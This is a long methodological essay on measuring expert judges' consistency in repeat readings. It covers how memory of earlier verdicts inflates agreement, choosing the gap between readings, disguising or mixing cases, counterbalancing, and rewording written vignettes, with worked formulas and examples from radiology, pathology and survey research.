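It takes far fewer readings to test whether a longer gap makes judges less likely to recognise old cases than to test whether it changes how often they agree with themselves. Suppose the true agreement is 90%, and judges copy 10% of their earlier verdicts after two weeks but 5% after four. They would agree with themselves on 91.0% of cases after two weeks and 90.5% after four. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a researcher would need about 52,000 repeat readings at each gap. With harder cases, on which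 the true agreement is 70%, she would still need about 14,000. To detect a drop in recognition from 40% to 31%, she would need about 440.

### What waiting costs

A longer gap also leaves more time for judges' standards to drift. A resident who gives a different diagnosis two years later may have become a better pathologist, but a repeatability study would count the change as inconsistency.

The copying model can include this. If m(t) is the share of verdicts a judge copies after a gap of t, and a(t) is how often she would agree with herself after that gap without any memory, the study observes

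A(t) = m(t) + (1 − m(t)) × a(t).

A longer gap lowers *m*, which brings the figure closer to the truth, but drift also lowers *a*, which moves the figure away again. In an invented example, a judge's ordinary consistency is 90%, and drift lowers *a* by 0.35 percentage points a month. That is about the rate the fingerprint retest would imply if drift caused all the extra inconsistency that appeared between one week and seven months.

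| Gap | Verdicts copied | Agreement without memory | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 10% | 89.8% | 90.8% |
| 4 weeks | 5% | 89.7% | 90.2% |
| 9 months | 1% | 86.9% | 87.0% |

In this example, the figure after nine months is off by three points, while the figure after two weeks is off by less than one. On borderline cases, with an ordinary consistency of 70%, copying after two weeks would add about three points, making the two errors about equal. If there is no drift, nine months is best in either case.

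Whether drift counts as an error depends on the question. A study of how much a judge wavers from one day to the next should exclude it, but a study of whether a patient would have got the same diagnosis last winter should include it, and needs a long gap anyway.

Some judges also drop out between readings. Of the 208 pathologists who finished the first phase of the breast biopsy study, 36 did not finish the second. If less careful judges are more likely to drop out, those who remain will look more consistent than the original group was.

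A gap also adds noise to comparisons. The FDA points out that when a radiologist reads an image alone and then immediately again with the software's marks, her inconsistency barely affects the comparison. If the two readings are in separate sessions, some of her verdicts will change for reasons unrelated to the software, so the study needs more readers or images to measure the software's effect.

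### Choosing a gap

Haygood and Evans think that waiting more than seven weeks between readings is probably unnecessary, and that three or four weeks is most likely enough. They consider the gap less important than their other recommendations, such as counterbalancing, leaving out unusual cases and using many images. They argue that when all the images are of the same kind, people recognise few of them even with no gap.

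The seven-week figure comes from the experiment with the 50-day gap, but the radiologists there saw each film for only three seconds. Campbell's pathologists, who had to make a diagnosis, said they still remembered almost a third of the slides after four weeks. Three or four weeks therefore looks a little short for judges who study each case properly.

Their ranking also suits comparisons of two conditions better than it suits studies of repeatability, where counterbalancing can't help and the gap matters more.

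If the researcher can't leave out striking cases, perhaps because the study is about a rare disease, that is a good reason to wait longer than seven weeks. Haygood and colleagues note that people may still remember after a year the pictures they haven't forgotten within a month, so a few extra weeks would make little difference. A gap of years works better, since radiologists recognised almost none of their own old mammograms, including those with cancers they had found. But some cases are remembered even then, as Haygood knew her forearm X-ray at once after four years. She and Evans write that if all cases were like that one, essentially no gap would be long enough.

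For a large set of similar images, four weeks seems a reasonable minimum. Several months would be safer if the cases are few, memorable or slow to read.

Researchers can also avoid a long wait by using cases the judge read long ago. CAP Today's *It's here* (2013) describes how the pathologist Thomas Bauer and his colleagues had two pathologists re-read their own cases from more than a year before. A coordinator gave each pathologist the same information as the first time, alternating between glass slides and scans from one case to the next. The rate of major discrepancies was about 1% on glass and 1.6% on screen. Over a year, drift seems to have changed few of the diagnoses that matter most to patients. But most of these were routine cases, and where the old and new diagnoses differed, a referee decided which was better, so the pathologists may have changed their minds more often than these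 rates indicate.

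## Choosing, altering and mixing images and objects

Haygood recognised a forearm X-ray after four years, so no practical gap between tests would have hidden it. Designers can therefore also leave out the most memorable cases, change how a case looks, or mix the repeats with so many new cases that feeling a case is familiar is only weak evidence that it is a repeat.

### Choosing cases that are hard to remember

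People remember pictures largely by their details. In an experiment by Vogt and Magnussen, described by Haygood and Evans, people scored 85% on a memory test for photographs of doors, but only 65% after the researchers removed distinctive details such as a decorative handle. If guessing would have scored 50%, as it does when half of the test pictures are old, removing the details cut people's advantage over guessing from 35 percentage points to 15.

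An old fracture or an oddly placed vein on an X-ray might be the equivalent of the door handle. Haygood and Evans call such features conceptual hooks, because people remember a detail better if they can name it or connect it to something they know. Experts can name more of what they see, so they find hooks that novices miss.

One film in the central-line experiment by Ryan and colleagues had a memorable feature of this kind. The patient had a rare but well-known quirk of anatomy, in which a large vein hangs in a fold of the lung's lining, and the line had curled into that vein. Lines in this vein are uncommon and the researchers had few films to choose from, so they kept it, but each radiologist saw it only once. This is a good way to use a striking case, because it makes the set look more like normal work and nobody has to judge the case twice.

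A designer can also make a case less striking by adding others like it. Evans and colleagues mention an older experiment with only one example of each type of abnormality, in which senior radiologists remembered the abnormal chest films as well as they remembered faces. The misplaced lines in Ryan's films were too common to stand out. Haygood and Evans suspect the lines would have helped radiologists recognise a film if only 5% or 10% of the set had contained them, but nobody has tested this. However, a set in which half the patients have a rare problem isn't much like normal work.

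Evans and colleagues tried to find the memorable cases by asking experts. For each of their two sets of X-rays, three radiologists sorted the films into groups they expected to be easy to recognise, difficult to recognise or in between. The table gives the share of films in each group that radiologists correctly labelled old or new in the immediate memory test.

| Experts' prediction | Chest films | Bone and joint films |
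|---|---|---|
| Easy to recognise | 68% | 86% |
| In between | 67% | 77% |
| Difficult to recognise | 61% | 68% |

The predictions worked for the bone and joint films but not for the chest films, where the differences could have been due to chance. The chest experts mostly agreed with one another, and all three chose the same group for 77 of the 108 films. But they were specialists with unlimited time, and they may have noticed subtle findings that the people taking the test, who saw each film for three seconds, did not. Chest films may also be so alike that there is little to predict. The bone and joint predictions may have worked partly because the three experts who made them had taken the memory test themselves three months earlier and might have remembered which films they had found easy.

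Even good predictions don't help very much. Dropping the third of the bone and joint films that the experts called easy would lower the share of correct answers from 77% to about 73%, and doing the same with the chest films would lower it from 65% to 64%. The real drop might be a bit larger, since the remaining films would also be more alike.

Leaving cases out also has a price, which is that the retest no longer represents the judge's work. Bertram, Stathonikos and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of digital microscopy*, review how laboratories check that pathologists can diagnose from scanned slides. They note that some teams excluded unusual and difficult cases, while another excluded very simple ones. The choice matters a lot. In an earlier study of animal tumours by Bertram, pathologists who read the same glass slides twice agreed with themselves on 82.5% of round cell tumours, a group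 that is hard to sort out with the standard stain alone, and on 93.2% of other tumours. Suppose a quarter of a laboratory's tumours are of the round cell type. A retest without them would put its pathologists' consistency at 93%, when the figure for their actual work is

(0.25 × 82.5%) + (0.75 × 93.2%) = 90.5%.

With striking cases the error could go in either direction, because some are obvious and others are hard to interpret. They may also matter most to the patient. Haygood and Evans advise leaving out cases with incidental findings that indicate serious illness, which is sensible if the question is about something else on the film. But if the judge has to find the serious illness, leaving out those cases would defeat the purpose. It's better to keep a few, allow a longer gap before the re-test, and report them separately.

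### Changing how a case looks

A designer who can't replace a memorable case may be able to disguise it. Each disguise hides something that might remind the judge of the first reading, but it may also change the question the judge is answering.

| Change | What it hides | What it might change |
|---|---|---|
| New case number, no name or dates | A label the judge may remember or have written down | Very little, if the medical history stays the same |
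| New labels and packaging, old marks removed | Signs that the judge has handled the object before | Very little, unless cleaning damages the object |
| Cropping | Incidental findings near the edge | The judge has less to search and less context |
| Mirroring or rotating | The layout of the image | Left and right, and whether the image looks normal |
| New section from the same tissue | The exact pattern of cells, and flaws in the slide | The tissue itself |

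New case numbers are easy to assign and prevent a judge from looking up her old notes, so there is no good reason to keep the old ones. Names may matter less than one would think. The German radiologists in the study by Fink and colleagues said they remembered 99 of the returning patients, but offered a name for only 3. That only tests whether seeing a film reminds a judge of the patient's name, so seeing the name might still remind her of the film.

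The medical history is harder to deal with because judges use it. Haygood and Evans point out that some studies have to reveal the patient's age, sex or reason for the X-ray. Bertram and colleagues recommend giving judges the same information at every reading. A radiologist who reads "cough and weight loss" in January and nothing in April might change her verdict because of the missing history. A designer who wants to remove the history should therefore remove it from both readings, but this is impossible if the first reading was part of the judge's ordinary work. The designer then has to either include the history in the second reading, which might help the judge recognise the patient, or accept that she is answering a slightly different question.

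Physical objects can have marks that judges might recognise. Monson and colleagues describe how the Ames staff cleaned and relabelled their bullets. Glass slides need similar care because they can have ink dots, chips and scratches, which also show up in scans.

Cropping a chest film can remove details that radiologists might recognise, such as a pacemaker or a curved spine. But radiologists sometimes miss an abnormality because they never look at the right spot, and a close crop around a nodule prevents that mistake. The retest would then measure how consistently they interpret nodules but not how consistently they find them.

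Mirroring is a better disguise for tissue slides, which have no right way up, than for chest films. A mirrored chest film shows the heart on the wrong side, which is a real but rare condition, so the change would make the film more memorable.

Thomas Bauer, who had earlier asked pathologists to re-read their own old cases, has since tried rotating the images. Bauer, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *A multicenter study to evaluate the analytical precision by pathologists*, tested a slide scanner made by Leica, which paid for the study. They took 202 small fields from scans of 69 slides and asked three pathologists to say which of 23 features, such as fat cells or a particular pigment, were in each field. Each pathologist read all the fields three times, more than two weeks apart. The fields were turned to a different angle each time (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees) to make them harder to remember.

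The three pathologists agreed with themselves on 96.0%, 95.3% and 89.2% of the features, or 93.5% overall, and with one another on 91.7%. So their verdicts mostly stayed the same after rotation. If rotation did change how they saw a field, the effect was small or memory hid it. By the reasoning applied earlier to the biopsies and bullets, memory can't have added more than the gap between overall self-agreement and agreement with one another, about two points, unless the pathologists changed their standards between readings.

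This was a fairly easy test. The researchers had already marked the fields, so pathologists had to name a feature without searching for it. A fat cell also looks much the same at any angle. A diagnosis that depends on how a whole tissue is organised may be harder to make when the layout is unfamiliar.

In *Statistical evaluation of reader variability in assessing the diagnostic performance*, Erickson-Bhatt, Simpson and Boppart (2020) had five readers grade 50 images and their mirror images, shuffled together in one session. The images showed the edges of breast tissue that surgeons had cut out, and were made by optical coherence tomography, which uses light to make a cross-section of tissue. The readers graded each image from 1 (confident there is no cancer) to 4 (confident there is).

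For each reader, the researchers calculated the average difference between the two grades they gave each image. The two readers with the most experience of breast images had averages of 0.08 and 0.10, so they changed at most four or five of their 50 grades. The other three had averages between 0.20 and 0.36. This could mean that experienced readers aren't confused by a mirror image, or that they are better at recognising the image and repeating their first grade.

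The design made recognition rather likely. If 100 images are shown in a completely random order, an average of about 33 others come between an image and its mirror image, and on average one of the 50 pairs appears one right after the other. The researchers don't report asking readers whether they noticed the mirrored pairs.

Neither team showed judges any unaltered repeats, so we don't know how much either disguise helped. A designer could find out by altering a random half of each judge's repeats and asking afterwards which cases looked familiar. If judges recognised the altered ones less often, the disguise worked. The designer would also need to check that the disguise hadn't changed the question, by showing either the original or the altered version to judges who had never seen the case. If both versions received each verdict equally often, the alteration would probably be harmless.

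A new tissue section goes further than any of these disguises, because the judge sees different tissue. A slide holds a very thin slice of tissue from a block, and a laboratory can cut another slice from the same block. In *Primary histologic diagnosis using automated whole slide imaging*, a 2006 study, pathologists diagnosed 25 old cases as if they were new and could ask for extra sections. They got the existing slide if the original pathologist had made the same request. Otherwise the laboratory cut a new one, so some of them judged tissue that the original pathologist had never seen.

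A small cancer may be visible in one slice and absent from the next, in which case a pathologist who changes her diagnosis could be right both times. Suppose she is 90% consistent on identical slides with two possible diagnoses, and that 4% of new sections call for the other diagnosis. She would match her first diagnosis on 90% of the unchanged sections and only 10% of the changed ones:

(0.96 × 0.90) + (0.04 × 0.10) = 87%.

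Using new sections understates the pathologist's consistency by three points. But the resulting 87% is the right figure for a patient who wants to know whether another slice would have led to the same diagnosis. Rewording a written case, the nearest equivalent for text, also risks changing what the judge is judging.

### Putting the cases in order

The order of the cases can help a judge remember them. Haygood and Evans explain that recognising one image can prime her to recognise the next if the same image followed it the first time. Each judge should therefore get a new random order at each reading. Haygood and Evans warn that some random-number generators produce the same list every time, so the designer has to check that the order changed.

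Some objects can't be reshuffled. In *Observer Performance in the Use of Digital and Optical Microscopy*, a 2014 study, some slides were tissue microarrays, which hold many small tissue samples side by side. The pathologists went through these samples in the same order every time.

People also tend to remember the first and last items in a series better than those in the middle, although the advantage for the first items is smaller when the set is large and shown quickly. A designer can make the repeated cases harder to remember by starting and ending the first session with cases that she won't repeat. If she has 50 cases to repeat, she might add five others at each end.

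A case's position also matters because judges' standards can change within a single session. Taylor-Phillips and her colleagues, who showed that readers speed up as a session goes on, also found that in sessions of 60 or 100 cases, readers either missed more abnormalities or raised fewer false alarms towards the end. They found no such change in sessions of 27 or 50. A judge who reads a film fifth in January and ninety-fifth in April might therefore change her verdict just because she is further into the session. Shuffling the order separately for each judge stops this from affecting the same films every time, and shorter sessions would remove the extra inconsistency that shuffling leaves.

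Doing other work between the two readings should help judges forget the cases, especially if that work is similar. In the 2014 study, eight pathologists and trainees read whole slides in two sessions and tissue microarrays in two others. A microarray session followed each whole-slide session to make the cases harder to recall. Both types of slide had the same two stains, so the microarrays probably interfered with memories of the whole slides more than unrelated work would have.

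### What a feeling of familiarity is worth

Adding new cases doesn't stop a judge from finding a repeat familiar. It changes what she can conclude from that. Let s be the share of repeats in the set, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The chance that a case which feels familiar really is a repeat is

P = (s × H) / (s × H + (1 − s) × F).

The German radiologists had a hit rate of 50.0% and a false-alarm rate of 20.2%. If half of the cases are repeats,

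P = (0.5 × 0.500) / (0.5 × 0.500 + 0.5 × 0.202) = 71%.

If one case in 20 is a repeat,

P = (0.05 × 0.500) / (0.05 × 0.500 + 0.95 × 0.202) = 11.5%.

| Share of repeats | Cases needed to include 25 repeats | Familiar cases per 100 | Chance that a familiar case is a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50 | 35 | 71% |
| 1 in 4 | 100 | 28 | 45% |
| 1 in 10 | 250 | 23 | 22% |
| 1 in 20 | 500 | 22 | 11.5% |

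A judge who reads only new cases will find about 20 in 100 familiar. If one case in ten is a repeat, she will find 23 familiar, so she is unlikely to notice anything odd about the set. Using one repeat in twenty halves again the value of familiarity as a clue that a case is a repeat, but she has to read another 250 cases. About one in ten therefore seems a reasonable compromise for judges who can't spend long on a retest.

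These calculations assume that H and F stay the same whatever the mixture, as Fink and colleagues also assumed when they calculated how rarely a radiologist would recognise a patient in a large research collection. But both rates may well change. Hundreds of similar new cases could make the repeats harder to remember and so lower H. A judge who finds a fifth of the cases familiar may also become stricter about which ones she calls familiar. If she kept the same d′ of 0.83 but cut her false alarms to 5%, her hit rate would drop to about 21%. If one case in 20 were a repeat, 18% of the cases she called familiar would then be repeats.

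Average recognition rates also hide how memorable the striking cases are. Suppose judges recognise a particular repeat 90% of the time and find only 1% of new cases equally familiar. Even if that repeat is only one case in 20, a case that seems this familiar will be the repeat about 83% of the time. Mixing in new cases can therefore disguise ordinary repeats, but not one as striking as the forearm X-ray.

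Mixing new cases with old ones helps when a judge thinks "I've seen this one" and has to decide whether to trust that thought. If her first reading leads her to copy her earlier verdict without realising it, the share of new cases makes no difference, except that the new cases may make her forget more.

Many researchers add far too few new cases to stop judges from inferring that a familiar case is a repeat. Bauer and colleagues added 12 "wild card" slides to their 69 to reduce recall, and *Roche Digital Pathology Dx whole slide imaging system* (2025) used the same numbers. Even if the wild cards were new at every session, 85% of the slides in later sessions were repeats. At the German rates, a slide that seemed familiar would then be a repeat 93% of the time.

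Teams that use a small share of repeats often end up with very few of them. In *An international comparison of retinopathy of prematurity grading performance* (2017), a study of an eye disease of premature babies, each reader graded 48 eye examinations, including six duplicates. That is a good mixture, and all the kappas for self-agreement were high. But a reader who changes her mind one time in five has a 26% chance of matching herself on all six (0.8⁶), so six repeats can't reliably identify an inconsistent reader.

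In *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease* (2026), two ophthalmologists judged 30 photographs for a severe form of the same disease, and saw ten of them twice. Each ophthalmologist's severity grades matched on all ten repeats. But one of them had graded 29 of the 30 photographs healthy, although 18 came from eyes with the severe form, which almost guaranteed a perfect match. A test with only a few repeats is more informative if it repeats cases that the judge might plausibly decide either way.

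### Why counterbalancing can't measure drift

When researchers compare two imaging methods, A and B, they can offset any remaining memory by counterbalancing the order, so that half the readers see A first and half see B first. As in the earlier example of film and screen, any points that memory adds to the second reading then go to B for half the readers and to A for the other half, and cancel out. Haygood and colleagues trace the advice to counterbalance to Charles Metz, who also told researchers to leave as long a gap as possible between readings.

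This works only if memory helps both methods equally. If a nodule is much easier to see on B, seeing B first may help a reader find it on A more than seeing A first helps on B. Suppose B is really better by D points, seeing B first adds eight points to A, and seeing A first adds only two points to B. The two groups will then measure differences of D + 2 and D − 8, and the average will be three points too low.

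Haygood and colleagues found counterbalancing in 22 of the 68 experiments they reviewed. In another six, the researchers chose the order at random, which is a less reliable way to balance it when there are few readers. If six readers each toss a coin to decide which method to start with, the chance of an even split is only 31%.

Practice is still uneven. In *The Hidden Variable in Radiological Accuracy* (2026), five emergency physicians read sets of images on three monitors, a week apart, and the researchers rotated the monitors among the physicians and the sets. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* (2026), six radiologists read all the chest films without software and then again with it, and the films were not in random order. The order of the two software settings was random, but the reading with software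 always came second, so any benefit from seeing the films again would make the software look better.

Bertram and colleagues mention a version in which each pathologist reads half of the cases on glass and half on screen in the first session, then swaps formats for the second. This also means that any change in her standards between sessions affects both formats equally.

None of this works if researchers want to measure the change in standards itself. To measure that drift, they compare January with April, and no judge can do the April reading first, so they can't reverse the order for half the group to cancel out the effect of memory. Every judge's result is therefore d + e, where d is drift and e is the effect of memory. Adding more judges makes that sum more precise but doesn't separate its two parts.

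In a 2013 study of how to estimate age from a bone in the foot, *The Utility of the Proximal Epiphysis of the Fifth Metatarsal*, the first author scored the same bones twice. The two scores matched for 77% of the female bones and 86% of the male ones. When they differed, the second was usually lower, although one-stage changes in female bones were more often upward. Only 15 scores changed, so this pattern may be chance. Even hundreds of changed scores would not show how far the scorer's standards had moved, because any scores the scorer remembered and repeated would hide part of the movement.

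The solution is to make each case a repeat for some judges and new for others, as already suggested for comparing reading times. Evans and colleagues did this in their memory tests by having a computer pick a different mix of old and new images for each radiologist. To measure drift, a designer could divide 100 films into two sets, X and Y, and the judges into two groups.

| | January | April |
|---|---|---|
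| Group 1 | X | X (repeats) mixed with Y (new) |
| Group 2 | Y | Y (repeats) mixed with X (new) |

The designer then compares all the January verdicts with the April verdicts on new films. Both groups and both sets contribute equally to each side, so it doesn't matter if one group is stricter or one set has more tuberculosis. The judges are seeing every film in the comparison for the first time, so memory can't affect it.

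Suppose the judges call 20% of the films positive in January. In April they call 30% of the new films positive, but only 28% of the repeats. The drift is 10 points, but the repeats show only 8 because the judges remember some of their earlier answers. In the copying model, m is therefore 0.20, as in the earlier example of the radiologist and the new guideline. The designer can measure the drift from the new films without knowing m.

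This solution requires judges to read twice as many films in April as in January, and the designer has to assume that the two groups drift by about the same amount. Comparing different judges on the same film is also less precise than comparing a judge with herself. With 20 judges and 50 films in each set, the margin of error on the drift is about 4 points either way, if we treat all the readings as independent. That is precise enough to detect a 10-point shift in the group, but not to measure m, because a two-point gap between new films and repeats would be smaller than the margin of error.

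With 50 films on each side, the margin of error for a single judge is about 17 points, so the design can't show whether she has drifted by 10 points. Re-testing her on the same films would give a more precise estimate, but memory may pull it towards zero.

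## Written cases and memory for one's earlier answer

Most of the judges discussed so far looked at images or objects, but people also judge texts, such as medical histories, job applications and complaints. The names, places and unusual events in a text can all help a reader remember it, just as an unusual vein can make an X-ray memorable. But a study designer can change a text far more freely than an X-ray.

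Survey researchers often put the same question to the same people twice, to see how reliable the question is or whether opinions have changed. They worry that people will simply repeat their first answer, so they have directly measured how well people remember it. Researchers working with X-rays have hardly done this.

### Separating memory from a stable opinion

Someone who gives the same answer twice may remember the first one or may just still think the same. In 1990, van Meurs and Saris worked out a way to tell these apart. They had members of a Dutch survey panel rate political parties and public services on ten-point scales, and about nine minutes later asked them whether they remembered their answers. Those who said yes had to repeat their answer, and those who said no had to guess it. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber describe and partly repeat this method in *Memory Effects in Repeated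 Survey Questions* (2020).

Of the people who said they remembered their earlier answer, 70% reproduced it correctly. So did 36% of those who said they didn't remember, either because their opinion hadn't changed or by luck. Van Meurs and Saris assumed that stable opinions and luck would account for the same share of correct answers in the first group, and attributed the remaining 34 percentage points to memory.

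Schwarz and colleagues tested whether 115 current and former students at a university in Barcelona remembered an earlier survey answer. Near the start of the survey, the students rated from 0 to 10 how easy they find it to deal with important problems in life. They got the same question again at the end, on average 20 minutes and 127 questions later. About two thirds said they remembered their first answer, and 66% of those reported it correctly, compared with 49% of the rest, a 17-point difference attributed to memory.

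The subtraction doesn't count everyone who remembers. A student who remembers answering 7, and would have said 7 again anyway, adds nothing to the 17 points. In the copying model, the 17 points correspond to the rise in agreement, A − a, and the share who remember corresponds to m. Solving for m among the students who said they remembered gives

m = (0.66 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.33.

So about a third of those who claimed to remember really did, or 22% of all the students.

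Two experiments in the German Internet Panel, a long-running online survey, allow the same calculation. Rettig, Blom and Höhne (2023), in *Memory Effects*, asked 1,858 people about environmentally friendly products and saving energy, and tested their memory of their answers about 20 minutes later. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, tested 3,809 panel members' memory of their answers to the same questions after four months. Both used scales from 0 to 10. The last column gives the result of the formula above for each experiment.

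| | Gap | Said they remembered | Right, if they said so | Right, if they didn't | Really remembered, out of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Meurs and Saris | 9 minutes | 71–85% | 70% | 36% | 38–45% |
| Rettig and colleagues | 20 minutes | 84% | 64% | 44% | 30% |
| Schwarz and colleagues | 20 minutes | 66% | 66% | 49% | 22% |
| Rettig and Struminskaya | 4 months | 31% | 34% | 27% | 3% |

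By this estimate, almost nobody remembered their earlier answers after four months. But these were one-line questions that people answered in seconds, and a judge who spends twenty minutes on a complicated case would probably remember her verdict for longer.

Van Meurs and Saris also tested people after two weeks, when about 40% gave the same answer. Stable opinions and luck could account for most of that 40%, since after nine minutes 36% of the people who said they remembered nothing also gave their earlier answer. Rettig and Struminskaya therefore seem too pessimistic when they conclude that many people still remembered and that two weeks may be too short.

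The method assumes that people who say they remember are otherwise like people who say they don't, which isn't quite true. In the 20-minute German experiment, 96% of the people who had chosen an endpoint of the scale said they remembered their answer, and 85% reproduced it. Among people who had chosen any other answer, 82% said they remembered it and 56% reproduced it. People with strong opinions are likely to feel sure of their earlier answer and also to give it again without remembering it. This could explain about 4 of the 20 points that the subtraction attributes to memory. Schwarz and colleagues note that some people may say they don't remember just to avoid another question, which would cause an error in the other direction.

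If judges also remember extreme verdicts best, memory may partly explain why verdicts at the ends of the scale were so stable in the fingerprint, bullet and biopsy retests. But Rettig and Struminskaya note that Revilla and Höhne found no such effect for extreme answers, and that Höhne's own results pointed slightly the other way.

The number of possible answers also affects how often people reproduce their earlier one. Rettig and colleagues report that 88% of people did so when Revilla and Höhne used a five-point scale, against about 60% on the 11-point scales. Matching an earlier answer by chance is easier with five options, so a high rate on a short scale is weak evidence of memory.

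### What makes people forget an answer

Van Meurs and Saris found that the effect of memory disappeared after 24 minutes, or about 70 questions, when the questions in between were on similar topics, and after 80 minutes when they were on other topics. These estimates exclude people who gave extreme answers. The difference supports filling the gap between readings with cases of the same kind.

Schwarz and colleagues tried to speed up forgetting. Right after the question about life's problems, half of the students spent a minute judging whether sentences containing fragments of that question and its possible answers were grammatical. If anything, the task backfired. Later, 75% of these students said they remembered their answer, compared with 58% of the others. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that the fragments reminded students of the question. So the filler should probably resemble the repeated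 case without reusing any of it.

A memory test can also serve as a reminder. About half the people in the four-month experiment had tried to reproduce their answers at the end of the first survey. Four months later, they were more likely than the others to say that they remembered their answers, whether or not they had reproduced them correctly the first time. If a study includes a third reading, the recognition probe should therefore come after it.

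Rettig and colleagues note that most of this research is about whether people can remember an answer, and that much less is known about whether remembering changes the next one. Schwarz and colleagues describe two studies that come closer to the second question. In 1992 McKelvie had people repeat a set of cognitive tasks after about three weeks, with different instructions on how far to rely on memory. He concluded that memory did not seriously inflate the agreement between the two attempts. In 2003 Marx and colleagues repeated health questionnaires after either two days or two weeks, found no significant difference in reliability, and concluded that any gap in that range would do. But you would also expect no difference if people still remembered their answers after two weeks, or if their health changed so little that they would give the same answers without remembering.

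### Asking about the same invented case again

Surveys mostly ask people about themselves. Vignette studies, which use short invented cases, are closer to a professional's work because people have to weigh the facts and decide.

Ashton (2000) reviewed research on professionals who judged the same material twice in experiments that resembled their normal work. He separated studies that repeated cases within one session from those that repeated the task days or months later, and found that average reliability differed between the two types and between professions. He called knowledge of the subject "quite meager".

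More recent studies have used kidney transplants. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked members of the public which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. They wanted to know whether developers can rely on such answers when building AI systems to reflect people's moral views. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers generated most of the pairs at random but repeated six pairs in every session, showing them twice per session in the second of their two studies.

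Each patient was described only by a list of facts, such as the years of life she would gain and how long she had been waiting. To hide the repeats, the team swapped the left and right patients and shuffled the order of the facts. Like mirroring an image, this changes the layout but not the content. But a person in the second study could see the same pair 20 times, which made the repeats harder to hide.

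Three of the six pairs were easy, meaning nearly everybody chose the same patient, and three were controversial. In the second study, people departed from their usual choice at most 1% of the time on the easy pairs and 12% to 14% of the time on the controversial pairs. Mouse slips should be about as common on both kinds, so they can explain at most about one percentage point of the instability.

These percentages aren't comparable with the repeatability figures for radiologists or pathologists, because Boerstler and colleagues count how often a person made her more frequent choice, while repeatability is how often two of her answers match. If she picks patient A in eight sessions and B in two, her stability is 80%. But of the 45 ways to pick two of the ten sessions, only 29 give matching answers (28 with A both times and one with B), so her repeatability is 64%. From the averages and spread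 that Boerstler and colleagues report, repeatability on the controversial pairs works out at about 80%, which means people changed their answer about one time in five.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with up to five sessions, up to three days apart. They also swapped sides and shuffled the facts. On average, people departed from their usual choice on 6% to 20% of showings, and more often when the facts favoured different choices. As in the firearms study, many people dropped out. Of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks, only 404 finished at least three sessions and were included in the analysis.

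In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave people sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by letting or making another die. People rated whether the person should act, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. According to *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), a summary on the philosophy blog Imperfect Cognitions, on average 49% of the ratings changed, but only 14% changed enough to alter the verdict. A move from "definitely should" to "probably should", for example, leaves the verdict the same.

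Asking judges to explain themselves can also change their verdicts. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds about whether a fact was relevant while reasoning about it, two of them about whether a patient's dependents should count. If a designer asks for reasons at only one reading, the retest will partly measure the effect of giving reasons.

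### Comparing sessions without repeating cases

Keswani and colleagues also compared sessions in a way that hardly depends on repeats. They fitted a statistical model to the 60 answers each person gave in a session, estimating how much weight she put on each of the eight facts about a patient. Then they used the models from two sessions to predict her choices on 10,000 random pairs and counted how often the predictions matched, correcting for chance much as kappa does.

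The match got worse as the time between sessions grew. Memory is unlikely to have had much effect, because about three quarters of the pairs in each session were new. Sixty answers give only a rough model, so two models of the same person would differ somewhat even if the person hadn't changed. But that roughness should be the same after one day as after ten, so the decline over time looks like drift. Some participants drifted towards a simpler rule that used fewer of the facts.

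*Reliability of actual and predicted judgments across time* has already tested the judge's rule as well as her answers. In that study, 33 undergraduates rated 50 invented public utility plants and did so again two weeks later. The researchers compared the consistency of the ratings with the consistency of models of each student's judgement. All the average reliabilities were significantly above zero, but, as with the firearms examiners, even weak consistency could produce that result.

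The method only works if the designer can reduce each case to a short list of facts. It measures the judge's general rule, so it can't show whether she would decide a particular case the same way again.

### Rewriting a case to hide it

Most real cases can't be disguised by shuffling, because they aren't lists. For a case in ordinary prose, the mildest disguise is to change names, dates and places. A stronger one is to paraphrase the whole text, which may remove the phrases a judge remembers, but the story stays the same.

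Even small changes to a case can affect how it is judged. A new name may suggest a different sex, age or nationality, so it should have the same associations as the old one. A paraphrase can easily make a fact sound more certain or more serious. If "she thinks she locked the door" becomes "she says she locked the door", a judge may reasonably see the case differently.

The question also needs to stay the same. In six studies with 719 participants in total, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (*Moral preference reversals*) found that people's judgment of which of two actions is more moral can reverse depending on how the researcher asks, even when the ways of asking should be equivalent. Survey researchers sometimes repeat a question with a different answer scale, which Schwarz and colleagues mention as a way to reduce memory effects somewhat. This is risky in a test of consistency, because the new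 scale may change the verdict.

So rewording can correct one error and introduce another. Take the earlier example of the judge whose agreement with herself rises from 90% to 92% because she copies a fifth of her verdicts. Now suppose that there are only two possible verdicts, and that rewording cuts the copying to 5% but flips the verdict she would otherwise give on 5% of cases. Her agreement without memory falls to

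(0.95 × 0.90) + (0.05 × 0.10) = 86%,

and the study records

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.86) = 86.7%.

Re-testing her with the original text overstates her consistency by two points, and re-testing her with the reworded text understates it by more than three. In this example, rewording adds more error than it removes if it flips more than about 3% of verdicts.

### Testing the new wording on other judges

A designer can check a paraphrase the same way as an altered image, by randomly giving judges who have never seen the case either the original or the paraphrase. If 30% call the original positive and 45% call the paraphrase positive, the rewording has probably changed the case.

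Checking whether a paraphrase changes verdicts takes many judges. Suppose 40 judges each read 50 cases, half in the original wording and half in the new one, so that 20 judges see each version of a case. If about a third of verdicts are positive, the margin of error on the difference between wordings is about 4 percentage points averaged over all cases, but 30 points for any single case. The designer can learn whether her paraphrases generally push verdicts one way, but usually not which ones do.

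Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out. If a new wording turns 10 judges in 100 from positive to negative and another 10 from negative to positive, both versions get the same share of positive verdicts. But a judge who read one version in January and the other in April would have a 20% chance of changing her verdict because of the wording. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make this kind of objection to earlier research on how wording affects moral judgement, all of which compared separate groups. They argue that such comparisons alone can't accurately show how large the effects are, so they tested the same people on different wordings.

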